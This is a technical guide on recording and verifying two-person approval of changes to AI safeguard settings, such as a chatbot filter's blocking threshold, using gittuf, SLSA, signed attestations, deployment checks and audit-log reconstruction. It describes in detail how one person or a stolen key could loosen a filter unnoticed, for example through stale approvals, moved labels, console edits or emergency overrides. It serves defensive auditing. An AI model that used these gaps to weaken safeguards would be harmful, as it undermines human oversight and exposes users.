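Someone could still forge Ben's approval even if he has a personal key. Malware on his laptop might use the key, and an administrator who controls the company's list of keys could register a new one in his name. The company should require two people to change that list, and should keep old versions of it to show which key was Ben's in March, even after he replaces it or leaves.

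For most teams, the practical choice is to use a reporting service for every change and require a personal signature when a change weakens a safeguard. Few people sign even their own commits, which Sharma and Kancherla attribute partly to the work of generating keys, registering them and configuring Git. Asking hundreds of engineers to sign every review would probably fail, but a safety team with five reviewers can manage it.

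### One change through gittuf

The open-source tool gittuf stores signed rules, a log of branch updates and signed approvals in the repository itself, so that any developer can check them without trusting the platform. It keeps these records under `refs/gittuf/`, outside the ordinary branches, so a plain `git clone` does not copy them. A company that moves its repository should use `git clone --mirror` instead.

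The company first writes a policy. In the notation that Yelgundhalli and colleagues use, a rule for Ana's team could be:

```
protect-main: {git:refs/heads/main}
    -> (2, {Ana, Ben, Dara})
```

Each update to `main` then needs signatures from two of the three named keys. The repository's owners sign the policy, and they can require two or more signatures to change it so that one administrator can't switch the rule off alone.

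Ana's edit would then go through these steps:

1. Ben reads the edit and signs an approval attestation. It names the branch, the revision that `main` points to now, and the tree hash that `main` will have after the merge. Git can compute this tree hash in advance. It can't do the same for the hash of the merge commit, which depends on the time of the merge.
2. Ana merges the edit on her computer and pushes it. Her gittuf client adds an entry to the reference state log, which records every update to a branch. The entry contains the branch name, the new commit's hash and the hash of the previous entry, and Ana's key signs it.
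3. Dara fetches the new commit and the log, and runs gittuf's verification. Her client checks that nobody has removed or reordered earlier entries, and finds the policy that was in force when Ana pushed.
4. The client checks Ana's signature on the log entry and Ben's on the attestation, and compares the new commit's tree hash with the one Ben signed. If everything matches, the update passes.

gittuf's design document specifies that a second signature from the key that signed the log entry doesn't count, so Ana can't approve her own update with the same key. The company must also avoid listing two of Ana's keys as if they belonged to different people.

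If Ana pushes 0.95 after Ben has signed for 0.90, the tree hashes differ and verification fails. Dara can then add a signed entry that revokes Ana's, and restore the last valid files in a new commit. Later updates to `main` also become invalid, even if two people signed them, because they build on Ana's change. Their authors have to submit them again.

gittuf finds the violation only after Ana has pushed, so it protects users only if the deployment system also runs the check before a release.

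Ben's approval becomes stale if another change reaches `main` after he signs, because his attestation then names the wrong starting point. He has to sign again. A merge queue causes the same problem when it combines Ana's edit with other people's. On a busy branch, Ben might have to sign several times for a one-line change. Keeping safeguard configuration in a separate repository that changes less often would reduce the repetition.

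The log keeps every version of the policy, so an auditor can use it in October to see which rule applied on 10 March, which GitHub's ruleset history would no longer show.

### Who signs when Ben clicks "approve" on GitHub

Most reviewers work on GitHub's website and would rather not run a separate signing command. A GitHub app for gittuf creates the signed record for them. According to gittuf's description, GitHub notifies the app of activity on pull requests, and whenever a user approves one, the app records an approval attestation in the repository, so the signature comes after Ben clicks to approve.

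The attestation also comes from the app. According to gittuf's documentation for the command that adds the app to a policy, the company registers a key for the app, and gittuf uses this key to verify the signatures on GitHub approvals. Ben doesn't sign anything with his own key. The attestation is evidence that GitHub notified the app of an approval from Ben's account, so the app is a reporting service like JFrog's.

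The difference matters in an attack like the one on Top.gg. A thief who stole Ben's browser session could click "approve", and the app would sign a valid attestation. A thief who stole the app's key could forge approvals from any reviewer. An approval would count as Ben's own decision only if it were signed with Ben's key, which gittuf also supports.

The Open Source Security Foundation hosts a copy of the app for public repositories, and a company can run its own. The company should do so for safeguard configuration, on a machine that the repository's administrators don't control. The app stores its attestations in the repository, so it needs permission to push there. The company should make sure that this permission doesn't let the app update `main`.

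Ben may withdraw his approval, or GitHub may dismiss it after a new commit. gittuf has a separate command for recording a dismissal, so a cancelled approval could look valid in an archive that contains only approvals.

### What the evaluation of gittuf measured

Yelgundhalli and colleagues tested gittuf on copies of the large repositories for Git itself and for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. They wrote access rules for each and created log entries for past updates. For Kubernetes, they wrote one rule for the main branch and 30 for particular files and folders, with more than 2,400 keys.

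gittuf's records made the repositories between 0.70% and 3.62% larger. Checking the branch rule in Kubernetes took between 0.022 and 0.095 seconds per update on average. With the file rules added, the average rose to between 0.29 and 0.59 seconds, and a check of 1,000 updates took almost seven minutes. These delays are small enough for daily use. The paper gives no separate figure for approval attestations, and it did not measure how much time people spend on signing, which is probably the larger cost.

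The researchers also examined seven past attacks on source code and concluded that gittuf could have protected against all of them. In one, an intruder compromised the server that held the code of the programming language PHP and added two malicious commits in the names of two maintainers. With gittuf, the intruder would also have needed a trusted key. The argument is convincing for attacks on a server, but the researchers designed gittuf themselves and analysed the attacks without recreating them.

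Several limits matter more to a team than speed:

- Everyone who pushes has to use gittuf. If Dara pushes with ordinary Git, or merges on GitHub's website, her client creates no log entry, and the log is incomplete until someone adds one.
- gittuf protects only what a rule names. The design document states that any key may sign changes to a branch that no rule covers, so a typing error in a branch name can leave the branch open.
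- A new user needs the owners' public keys from a source other than the platform. Otherwise an intruder could supply a false repository together with false keys.
- The protection starts when the company sets gittuf up, and gittuf assumes that all earlier changes were valid.
- In version 0.12.0 the software did not automatically verify new log entries when it fetched them, according to gittuf's design document. The company has to schedule the check.

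The software is also young. PureOS's *gittuf* describes version 0.9.0 as alpha software and advises against using it as the main way to enforce a repository's security. Debian's *gittuf* page lists version 0.15.0, so a team should check whether the warning still applies to the release it installs. Companies that keep prompts in one repository and thresholds in another may want a shared policy, but ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gittuf* describes version 0.11.0's support for multiple repositories as experimental. For now it makes sense to run gittuf alongside GitHub's branch rules, which can block a bad merge.

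### What SLSA's levels require

SLSA's Source Track, in version 1.2, describes the evidence that a platform should produce and leaves the choice of tool to the company. The levels build on one another:

| Level | Main requirement | What it would show about Ana's edit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The platform keeps a complete history and issues signed evidence for each new revision | Ana's account added 0.90 to `main` at 14:05 |
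| 3 | The platform continuously enforces the company's own rules on named branches | The required tests, for example, were in force and passed |
| 4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change on protected branches | Ana and Ben both accepted 0.90 |

Because trusted persons are human, an AI agent's approval can't be one of the two that Level 4 requires.

Both people must accept the final revision, and an approval normally counts for only one branch. SLSA makes an exception for well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release branch. If the company creates `release/june` directly from `main`, Ben doesn't have to approve the threshold again.

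SLSA specifies that if a company exempts a "trusted robot" from review, no one person should be able to influence the robot's identity or code. It does not mention the robot's inputs, which can matter just as much. Suppose a bot copies thresholds from a spreadsheet into the settings file every night. Even if two people have reviewed the bot's code, anyone who can edit the spreadsheet alone can change the thresholds alone. A company should exempt such a bot only if a second person approves changes to the spreadsheet.

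A control's continuity restarts whenever someone turns the control off and on again. Suppose the company turns on two-person review on 1 March, when `main` is at revision `a`. Under SLSA, the control covers revisions from the next one, `b`, onward, with no claim about `a` or anything earlier. On 20 March an administrator turns the rule off, adds revision `c` without a second reviewer and turns the rule back on. Continuity then restarts from the next revision, `d`.

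The restart doesn't supply the approval missing at `c`. If the administrator set the threshold to 0.98 at `c` and Ben later approves a spelling correction in `d`, the live threshold is still 0.98 and only one person has ever accepted it. The same is true of any threshold that was already in `a` when the company adopted the rule. A team that adopts two-person control, or restores it after a lapse, should therefore have a second person approve the complete current settings as well as later edits.

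### Detailed evidence and the summary

SLSA separates two kinds of attestation. Source provenance records how a revision got onto a branch, such as who took part and which rules applied. The platform must create it when the branch changes, because one written months later would be much weaker evidence. The source verification summary attestation gives the result of checking those details. An auditor can read it quickly, but it doesn't name Ana or Ben. SLSA's example contains the revision's hash, the repository, the verifier, the time, the policy, the word "PASSED" and the level reached.

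The summary has a standard format so that different tools can read it. SLSA leaves the format of provenance open because platforms work differently, and requires each platform to document its own format. It mentions a "code review" attestation as one possibility but doesn't define the contents, so one company's version might contain the approved hash and the reviewer's key, and another's only the word "reviewed".

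A company can add its own labels to the summary if they begin with `ORG_SOURCE_`. Ana's company could use `ORG_SOURCE_SAFETY_APPROVED` to show that the safety team had accepted a revision. The company decides what its label means, so an outsider also needs the definition. The summary's list of permitted levels in version 1.2 stops at Level 3, although the track has a Level 4. The summary also does not show how long a control has run without a lapse, but SLSA lists this as a possible future addition.

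An auditor who wants to know whether Ben approved 0.90 should therefore ask for the provenance and check that the expected person or service signed it.

### What Ben's attestation should contain

A signature proves that a key signed some data, but it doesn't show why the person signed. Ben might sign because he wrote a change, because he read it, or because he accepts responsibility for its release. For drug makers and other companies that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates, 21 CFR 11.50 requires a signed electronic record to contain the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. This information must also appear when someone displays or prints the record.

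Affecting safety isn't enough to bring a chatbot's settings under the rule, but the rule is a good model. A sufficient attestation for Ana's edit would contain the fields below, with complete hashes in place of the table's descriptions of them.

| Field | Ben's entry | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Approval for release to the public service | Separates consent from authorship or a reading without consent |
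| Signer | Ben's full name, staff number and key fingerprint | Connects the key to a person |
| Authority | Safety team reviewer, under version 12 of the approval policy | Shows that Ben could approve thresholds that day |
| Author and last person to push | Ana, for both | Shows that Ben did not approve his own edit |
| Repository and branch | The chatbot's settings repository, `refs/heads/main` | Prevents reuse on another branch |
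| State before the merge | Hash of the revision `main` pointed to | Prevents reuse to bring back old settings |
| Approved revision | Hash beginning with 4c1e | Identifies the text Ben read |
| Expected result | Tree hash of `main` after the merge | Allows a comparison with the merged files |
| Effect | Blocking threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.90, so the filter blocks less | Shows what Ben knew he was accepting |
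| Conditions | None | Keeps any condition inside the signed text |
| Pull request | Its address | Leads to the discussion and test results |
| Time of signing | 14:00 UTC on 10 March | Helps to establish the order of events |

Software should fill in most of these fields. It should work out the effect from the files, because Ana could otherwise describe a weaker filter as "tidy up settings". It should then show Ben the completed statement and ask him to sign it. The effect field can't prove that Ben thought about the threshold, but it would make it hard for him to claim later that he hadn't been told.

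The time in an attestation isn't reliable on its own, because it comes from Ben's computer and he could set the clock back. gittuf's log shows the order of its entries, but their times also come from users' computers. To prove that an approval existed by a certain time, the company could send each attestation to a timestamp service that neither Ben nor Ana controls.

gittuf's own approval format covers only the branch, the state before the merge and the expected result. A company that uses gittuf would have to put the other fields in a second signed statement and write its own check for them.

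Ben can't erase his signature. If he changes his mind before the merge, he should sign a withdrawal that identifies the original attestation. The release check should look for withdrawals before it accepts an approval.

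## Linking the approval to the configuration that went live

Ben approved Ana's edit at 14:00 on 10 March and GitHub merged it at 14:05. This doesn't prove he approved the settings before users got them, since Ana could have loaded her file onto the servers that morning. The deployment system may also have packaged a different revision from the one Ben approved. Someone may also redeploy a package from January, when a one-week trial set the threshold to 0.95. Two people approved that package at the time, but nobody has approved using it again.

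Manji expects auditors who apply SOC 2, a standard for judging service companies' controls, to test the changes that reached production. Only five of the 786 merges at Bashi AI were releases to production, so an auditor there would need to know which earlier changes each release included.

### The moment of effect

The moment of effect is when a new setting first influences how the service handles a real user's request. This moment depends on how the setting reaches the service.

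| How the setting arrives | Moment of effect | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| In a file deployed with the code | The first server with the new file accepts a user's request | The file's hash and the time, logged by each server |
| As a prompt fetched while the service runs | A server first uses the new text | The prompt's hash, logged with each request |
| Through a feature flag | A server first applies the flag's new value | The flag tool's history and the servers' logs |
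| In a staged rollout | The first user in the first group gets the new setting | The start time and size of each stage |

A system prompt that servers fetch at runtime can change without a deployment. Suppose the servers reread it from a database every five minutes. If someone edits it there at 15:00, some users get the new prompt almost immediately and everyone has it by 15:05, but the deployment log has no entry for the change.

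A feature flag is a switch or value that a running service reads from a separate tool. Engineers often deploy the code behind a flag weeks before they turn it on, so approval of the code doesn't cover the later decision to activate it. The service also needs a default value for when it can't reach the flag tool. If the default for a chemistry filter is "off", an outage of the flag tool disables the filter without anyone editing anything. The default should be the stricter value, and changing it should need the same approval as changing the flag.

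In a staged rollout, the company might apply the 0.90 setting to 1% of users on Monday and to everybody on Friday. Ben has to approve the change before Monday. If he approves only the 1% trial, Friday's expansion needs another approval.

### The chain for Ana's change

An investigator can follow Ana's edit from approval to activation if each record includes an identifier from the record before it. After the merge, the build system packages the settings and computes a hash of the package's contents, called a digest.

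| Step | Identifier | Record | Connection to the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved revision | Commit 4c1e | Ben's approval, 14:00 | |
| Merged revision | Commit b07d | Pull request, 14:05 | Comparison of the two revisions' files |
| Packaged configuration | Digest 93fa | Build record, 14:12 | The build record lists b07d as the source |
| Deployment | Deployment 5182 | Deployment record, 14:20 | The record lists 93fa and the public service |
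| Activation | Digest 93fa | Server logs, 14:26 to 14:41 | Each server logs the digest of the package it loaded |

The change took effect at 14:26, when the first server began to use 0.90. Each server should compute the digest from the package it has loaded. If it only repeats the digest in its instructions, the log records what the deployment system requested, which may differ from what the server loaded.

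Suppose the deployment record contains `chatbot-config:latest` instead of 93fa. "Latest" is a label that the build system moves to each new package, so by October it identifies a package that didn't exist in March. The investigator can look for the last package the system built before 14:20. That is probably the right one, but Dara could have moved the label by hand at 14:19. Ben's approval and the merge record are still genuine, but they don't prove which threshold went live. If the servers didn't log a digest either, the investigator may never find out.

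Labels can also make a check at deployment unreliable. The deployment system might check package 93fa under the label "latest", and the label might then move to another package before the servers download it. The system should look up the digest once, before the check, and use only the digest afterwards. Branch names and prompt labels such as "production" carry the same risk.

### Refusing configuration without a valid approval

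The company can have its deployment system verify the chain before it releases anything. For Ana's change, the check would do the following:

1. Take digest 93fa from the deployment request, and refuse any request that contains only a label.
2. Find the build record, verify its signature and read the source revision, b07d.
3. Find Ben's approval, and confirm that it covers the settings in b07d, applies to the public service and has not been withdrawn.
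4. Confirm that Ben was allowed to approve thresholds and was neither the author nor the last person to push.
5. Release the package, and save the result with the digest, the time and the version of the rules.

January's package would pass all of these tests, so the check should reject any package older than the live one unless someone approves restoring it.

Google (2019) announced a check of this kind for Borg, the system that runs its software across its machines. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains the design. Google's build system produces a signed certificate that lists the sources behind each package. Every service has a policy on which code and configuration may run under its identity, and engineers can change the policy only through review. When someone asks to start a job, Borg runs the check before issuing the certificate the job needs to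 identify itself to other services. If the job breaks the policy, Borg doesn't start it, even if the person who asked has permission to deploy.

By default, the policy also covers settings that an engineer supplies at deployment, so nobody can change a command-line value without review. This would stop Ana from starting the chatbot with 0.90 as a parameter while the approved file still contained 0.70.

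The check confirms review only indirectly. It requires code to come from a specified place in Google's repository, which Google says "generally implies" that the code was reviewed. An auditor would still need the review record, and can search for it because Google keeps the source for at least 18 months.

Google also allows weaker policies for services without access to sensitive data, and uses other controls for iterative machine-learning work that doesn't suit review before every deployment. But a moderation service might handle little sensitive data and still protect millions of people, so a company that copies the design should require full checks for safeguard configuration, whatever data the service holds.

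A check at the start of a job can't cover a prompt that the service fetches an hour later. The service would have to verify the approval each time it loads a prompt, and keep using the last approved text if verification fails.

Google sells part of this protection to other companies. Its *Deploy only what you trust* describes a product for Google's Kubernetes service that blocks software packages without the required signatures and logs the failed attempts to deploy them. The product would protect Ana's threshold only if the signed package contained the settings.

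### Approval by someone who did not start the deployment

GitHub can hold a deployment until a named reviewer approves it. A team creates an "environment", such as production, and lists its reviewers. If the team turns on the option to prevent self-review, the person who started the deployment can't approve it. Administrators can deploy without approval unless the team turns that ability off.

This option prevents the person who started a deployment from approving it, but it doesn't exclude the author of the change. Many companies deploy automatically after each merge, and the person who merged then counts as having started the deployment. If Ben merges Ana's pull request, Ana may be able to approve the deployment of her own edit. The company should keep the required review on the pull request and use the deployment approval as an additional check, mainly on timing. The approval page should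 show the reviewer the old and new thresholds, not just a deployment number.

### Blocking or only logging

A company can also let every deployment through and send an alert when approval is missing. This is easier to introduce, because a fault in the check can't hold up an urgent fix. But users are exposed until somebody acts on the alert. Suppose the chatbot receives a million requests a day and one in 500 scores from 0.70 to just under 0.90. If the check runs once a day, up to 2,000 of those requests could reach the model before anyone learns the threshold changed.

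If the company can show that blocking was on, a completed deployment is itself evidence that the package passed. With logging alone, no alerts may mean either that every change was approved or that the alerts had stopped working.

Google blocks jobs that fail its check at deployment, and a separate process runs at least once a day to look for running jobs that no longer meet their policies. A sensible way to start is to log failures for a few weeks, correct the false alarms and then begin blocking. If the check itself stops working, the servers should keep the last approved configuration.

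### When tests move to after the merge

Most teams test a change before they merge it, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has moved away from this. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. At the September rate of roughly one merge every three seconds, about 200 more changes would arrive during a ten-minute test run.

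A merge queue that locks the whole repository doesn't work at Anthropic's volume of 30,000 merges a day, according to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*. Anthropic therefore concentrates its automated tests between merge and deployment, and Claude repairs the resulting conflicts.

When tests run after merge, a merge record doesn't show that a change passed them. Manji points out that a company that moves its tests must collect the evidence where they now run. For Ana's change, the investigator would need the test results for package 93fa and proof that the deployment system waited for them. Small companies can have this problem too. At Bashi AI, one of the security tests ran only after merge.

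If Ana and Dara edit the same settings file and Claude resolves the conflict after the merge, the resulting file may contain a threshold that Ben never saw. The deployment check should compare the final settings with the approved ones and request a new approval if they differ.

Anthropic moved its tests, but it may not have moved its approvals. Clinton wrote in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that an internal agent merges more than half of the company's code, while engineers own "final approval". The record of who merged a change is therefore weak evidence of who approved it.

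Anthropic also replaced Git with Scion, a system that seven engineers built and moved the company to in five months. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion* quotes Anthropic as saying that this team still reviews every change request but looks at its intent and doesn't read every line. That is risky for safeguard configuration, because a reviewer looking at intent could miss that Ana typed 9.0 instead of 0.90. @IT reports that Scion supports access rules for individual directories, and that the review tool can tell a change to comments from a change to sensitive logic. A company could use similar features to require a full reading of every safeguard change.

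Few companies merge 30,000 changes a day, and most can keep testing before the merge, but the volume of changes is growing outside Anthropic too. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reported that code pushes on its platform rose by 50% in a year and automated test and deployment runs by 40%. GitLab sells products for handling this growth, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem.

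### Settings changed in a console or through an API

Some safeguards never pass through a repository. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers language models through Amazon Bedrock, and customers can add Guardrails, which filter what users send and what the models answer. According to AWS's *Modify your guardrail*, customers can edit a guardrail in a web console or through the API. Neither method requires a commit or a pull request.

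CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records these edits by default. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, in its edition for the European Sovereign Cloud, says the log records who made each request, when, from which IP address and with what parameters. The page doesn't mention an approver, and its sample entries have no field for one, although none of them shows a guardrail edit. The company must set up a "trail" to keep a lasting record, because the default view covers only recent events.

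An investigator therefore has to look for the approval elsewhere. *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened*, a guide from the security software company Elastic, recommends reading the parameters of an `UpdateGuardrail` event to see which protections the caller weakened, and separately confirming that a related change request exists.

An edit to a guardrail may not take effect immediately. A guardrail has a working draft that staff can edit and numbered versions that stay fixed. If the chatbot uses the draft, an edit affects users almost immediately, but if it uses version 3, users see no difference until someone creates version 4 and switches the chatbot to it. `ApplyGuardrail` events can show when the switch happened, because they normally include the guardrail's identifier and version. AWS doesn't log these events by default and charges extra for them. If the organisation enforces a guardrail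 centrally and a request doesn't specify one, the identifier and version fields both contain only "ENFORCED". The entry still lists the guardrail, but AWS's sample shows no version, so, as with "latest", an investigator can't use the entry to link the approval to the version that was live.

The best remedy is to keep the guardrail's settings in the repository and let only the deployment system edit the live guardrail. That system can save AWS's request ID next to the approved revision, linking the CloudTrail entry to Ben's approval. An edit by any other identity should trigger an alert.

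### Change requests in feature-flag tools

Some feature-flag tools, including LaunchDarkly and Unleash, can hold an edit as a request until a colleague approves it. The tool then records the requester, the proposed change, the approver and the time the change was applied in one place. This is more convenient for an investigator than CloudTrail, whose logs they would have to match with records from a separate approval system.

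The company has to require these requests for the production environment, and should check who can bypass them and confirm that edits through the API follow the same rule. Even then, two sound approvals can combine badly, as they can in a merge queue. Ben might approve a request to extend a flag from 5% to 50% of users while Dara approves another that changes the flag's threshold from 0.75 to 0.90. Half the users would then get 0.90, which neither approver agreed to. The tool should show each approver the complete resulting settings, and require new approval if those settings change before it applies the request.

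### Emergency changes

Only the on-call engineers who can bypass the branch rules should be able to use the emergency deployment procedure, and that permission should expire after about an hour. An engineer may tighten a filter alone. To loosen one, the engineer should first try restoring the last approved configuration, and should need a colleague's agreement by phone for anything weaker than that.

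Google requires a developer who overrides its check to submit a justification. The system logs the details of the job with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. For a safeguard change, the company should also record:

- the old and new settings, with their digests
- the moment of effect
- the name of anyone who agreed by phone
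- the deadline for review and the time at which the change expires.

Google's description doesn't set a deadline for later review, so each company has to choose one. Four hours is reasonable for a loosened safeguard, and the end of the next working day for a tightened one. If nobody approves a loosened setting in time, the system should restore the last approved value automatically. It shouldn't do this with a tightened setting, because that could reopen the gap the engineer closed. An overdue review of a tightened setting should go to a manager.

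Suppose a faulty classifier update makes the chatbot block almost everything at 03:00 on a Saturday. The earlier version won't load and nobody answers the phone, so Ana breaches the procedure by raising the threshold to 0.95 alone. Ben approves the change at 06:30. The record should show that 0.95 was live for three and a half hours before Ben approved it, and that Ana acted without the required call.

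Ben's approval can't be backdated or counted as prior approval. He had no chance to stop the change during those hours, and by 06:30 he knew whether anything had gone wrong, so agreeing was easier than it would have been at 03:00. Recording this honestly need not count heavily against the company, since Manji expects SOC 2 auditors to distinguish later approval under a recorded emergency procedure from no approval at all. Reports should count changes with prior approval, later approval and no approval separately. If a company approved 96 of its 100 changes before they took effect and the other four afterwards, "100% approved" would hide the fact that four went live on one person's decision.

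## Reconstructing approvals after an incident

Suppose the chatbot gives a user dangerous chemistry instructions on the evening of Thursday 1 October 2026. Ana's 0.90 threshold went live that afternoon, and the company asks an investigator whether a second person approved it beforehand. Ana's manager has already opened the pull request and seen a green tick beside Ben's name.

The tick doesn't show which revision Ben approved or whether he approved it before it reached users, so the investigator should start from the setting that was live and work back to an approval. This takes seven steps, and the first is urgent because GitHub deletes some of the evidence after a week.

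### Step 1: save the records that expire

GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization* says that most events are kept for 180 days, but Git events such as pushes are kept for only seven. The table lists the records in the order the investigator would lose them.

| Record | Lifetime | Expiry for a merge on 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Git events in the audit log | 7 days | 8 October |
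| Transcripts of Claude Code sessions | About 30 days | About 31 October |
| Pushes in GitHub's Events API | 30 days | 31 October |
| Test runs, with their results and logs | 90 days by default | 30 December |
| Other events in the audit log | 180 days | 30 March 2027 |
| Ruleset history | 180 days | 30 March 2027 |
| Reviews | Nobody can delete them, but people can edit the text | Save at once |

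If agents work through employees' accounts, transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may be the only evidence that an agent submitted an approval. They are stored on the developer's own computer, so the investigator has to ask for them quickly.

Two of these lifetimes used to be longer. GitHub's *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed, /timeline* (2024) announced a cut from 90 days to 30 for the Events API, a public feed of recent activity. Until October 2026, GitHub also kept test results for more than 400 days. It now deletes them on the same schedule as test logs, according to its *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (2026). A company can set this period to up to 400 days for a private repository and up to 90 for a public one. GitHub's *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses, artifacts*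 says a new setting applies only to new records, so raising the limit after an incident doesn't extend how long GitHub keeps older results, and the investigator has to download them before they are deleted.

The audit log is easy to misread. Only an organisation's owners can open it, and it shows the past three months unless the user enters an earlier date. One of GitHub's programming interfaces can read back up to seven months, and another only 90 to 120 days. An investigator who uses the second in March could find nothing from October and wrongly conclude that nothing happened. Exports of Git events also leave out anything a user did in the browser or through the API. If Ana merged in the browser, the export will contain her push from the command line but not the update to `main`.

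The company's GitHub plan also affects what evidence is available. According to GitHub's guide to its investigation tools, customers on the Free and Team plans can't see Git events. They can still use the activity view, though it is less complete than an audit log export. On a self-hosted server, the owner chooses how long to keep the audit log, and the server permanently removes older data, according to GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise*.

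A company with an enterprise account can avoid most of these losses by continuously sending its audit log to its own system, but it has to set this up before the incident. GitHub also recommends turning on logging of API requests and IP addresses, which are both off by default. These details could help show whether Ben approved from his usual address or software submitted the approval for him.

An investigator who gets an empty export should try again, because the audit log may have been temporarily unavailable. GitHub (2026) reported that on 1 April the log's history was unavailable for 28 minutes and new events arrived up to 29 minutes late, although none were lost. The investigator should repeat important exports the next day and record who made each one, when, and with which filters. If Ana or Ben owns the organisation's GitHub account, somebody else should make the exports.

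### Steps 2 to 7: work back from the live setting

2. **Establish what was live, and from when.** The servers' logs and the build record should give the revision and the time. If they don't, the investigator can search the request logs for the first message that scored between 0.70 and 0.90 and still reached the model. The new threshold must have been live by then.

3. **Find the pull request.** The first command below lists every change to the settings file on `main`, newest first. The investigator looks for the commit that put 0.90 into the live revision, then for the pull request it came from. It is risky to accept the pull request that Ana's manager happened to open, because somebody may have changed the same line again later.

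4. **Retrieve every review.** The useful fields are the account, the state, the time and the revision. GitHub returns reviews in chronological order, 30 to a page unless the user asks for more, so on a long pull request the first page leaves out the latest approvals. The second command fetches all the pages.

5. **Retrieve every test run on the final revision.** GitHub normally returns only the latest attempt at each test. If a test failed before the merge and passed when someone re-ran it afterwards, the investigator would see only the pass. The third command asks for every attempt. If a run seems to be missing, the audit log may contain a `workflows.delete_workflow_run` event, which shows that somebody deleted one.

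6. **Reconstruct the rules that applied.** The ruleset history and Rule Insights are the best sources. GitHub's *Repositories* (2025) describes the history as a feature for administrators of GitHub Enterprise, so a company on a smaller plan may have to use the audit log. The investigator should look there for changes to branch protection around the time of the merge, and for `protected_branch.policy_override`, which marks an administrator's override. Searches for past rule evaluations also need care. In the self-hosted edition, GitHub returns one day of results by default and a month at most.

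7. **Look for other routes.** A sound pull request doesn't help if the live value came from a console edit, a feature flag or an old package. The investigator should compare the approved file with what the servers loaded, and check whether every commit on `main` belongs to a pull request.

```
git log --first-parent -m -p main -- safeguards/thresholds.yaml

gh api --paginate "repos/example-co/settings/pulls/412/reviews?per_page=100"

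gh api --paginate "repos/example-co/settings/commits/REVISION/check-runs?filter=all"
```

In the third command, `REVISION` is the last commit in the pull request, even if the company squashes its merges, because the tests that ran before the merge belong to that commit.

### Ben's two approvals

The investigator finds the following events, with all times in UTC.

| Time | Event | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
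| 14:02 | Ben approves revision 1 | 0.75 |
| 14:05 | Ana pushes revision 2 | 0.90 |
| 14:06 | Ana merges the pull request | 0.90 |
| 14:20 | The first server starts to use the new file | 0.90 |
| 15:10 | Ben approves revision 2 | 0.90 |

Ben approved 0.90 only after the public service had been running it for 50 minutes on Ana's decision alone.

The pull request page makes it look as if Ben approved the change before it was merged. The pull request is marked as merged, with a tick beside Ben's name, and his latest review is for the revision that users got. The event history shows that the last approval came after the merge, but a manager who only wants to know whether Ben approved has no reason to read it.

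A script can make the same mistake if it checks separately whether Ben approved before the merge and whether he approved the merged revision. Both checks pass because his 14:02 approval came before the merge and his 15:10 approval was for the merged revision, but neither approval meets both conditions. The script has to test the revision and time of each review together.

The review from 14:02 is still marked "approved". If GitHub had been dismissing stale approvals, Ana's push at 14:05 would have changed that to "dismissed". The setting was therefore probably off, and GitHub may have accepted Ben's approval of 0.75 as permission to merge 0.90. The investigator can confirm the setting in the ruleset history. The tests also need checking, because if they normally take four minutes, none could have finished on revision 2 in the minute before Ana merged it.

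Mixing time zones can make a late approval look as if it came before the change. GitHub's API reports times in UTC, but a server in London might log local time, which is an hour ahead on 1 October. The server would then log the new file as going live at 15:20 instead of 14:20 UTC, so Ben's approval at 15:10 UTC would appear to come ten minutes before the change instead of 50 minutes after it. The investigator should convert every time to UTC before ordering the events.

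### A check of 786 merges at Bashi AI

Manji, the technical lead of Bashi AI, did this kind of reconstruction for the company's whole repository. Bashi AI makes software that reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit reports for investment funds. Its clients wanted to know how it protects their confidential documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit and had chosen to use GitHub approvals as evidence of control.

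The engineering team was Manji and two engineers, who all used Claude Code. Manji ran many sessions in parallel, all under Manji's own GitHub account. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, and no agent had its own account.

The study covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji linked 657 of them to agents. In 229 cases, the commits or description contained an explicit marker, such as a line naming an agent as co-author. The other 428 had no marker but came from the lead's account, which agents nearly always used to open pull requests. Transcripts survived for 342 unmarked requests and confirmed the link to an agent in 330 of them.

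Manji then checked whether each merge had a prior approval and a prior passing test, both for the exact revision merged. In simplified form, the check is:

```
approved = at least one review where
             state is APPROVED
             reviewer is not the author
             review time is before merge time
             reviewed revision = final revision

tested   = the latest test run on the final revision
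           that started before the merge
             succeeded, and
             finished before the merge

passes   = approved and tested
```

An approval also had to be the reviewer's latest review before the merge, and dismissed approvals didn't count. Ana's merge would fail because the only review before the 14:06 merge was the one at 14:02, which was for revision 1.

The check took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could run it every night. The results below leave out 63 pull requests from a bot that updates third-party software.

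| Period | Merges | Prior approval of the merged revision | Prior passing test on the merged revision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, into `main` only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

During setup, administrators could merge without approval, and only 26% of merges passed the check. On 264 merges, nobody but the author had approved any revision beforehand, and another 22 had approval only for an earlier revision. Tests were rarely the reason a merge failed the check.

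GitHub was blocking any merge into `main` that lacked an approval or a passing test, so the perfect score on `main` from 3 October mainly confirms that the block worked. The check was more useful where the block was off or didn't apply.

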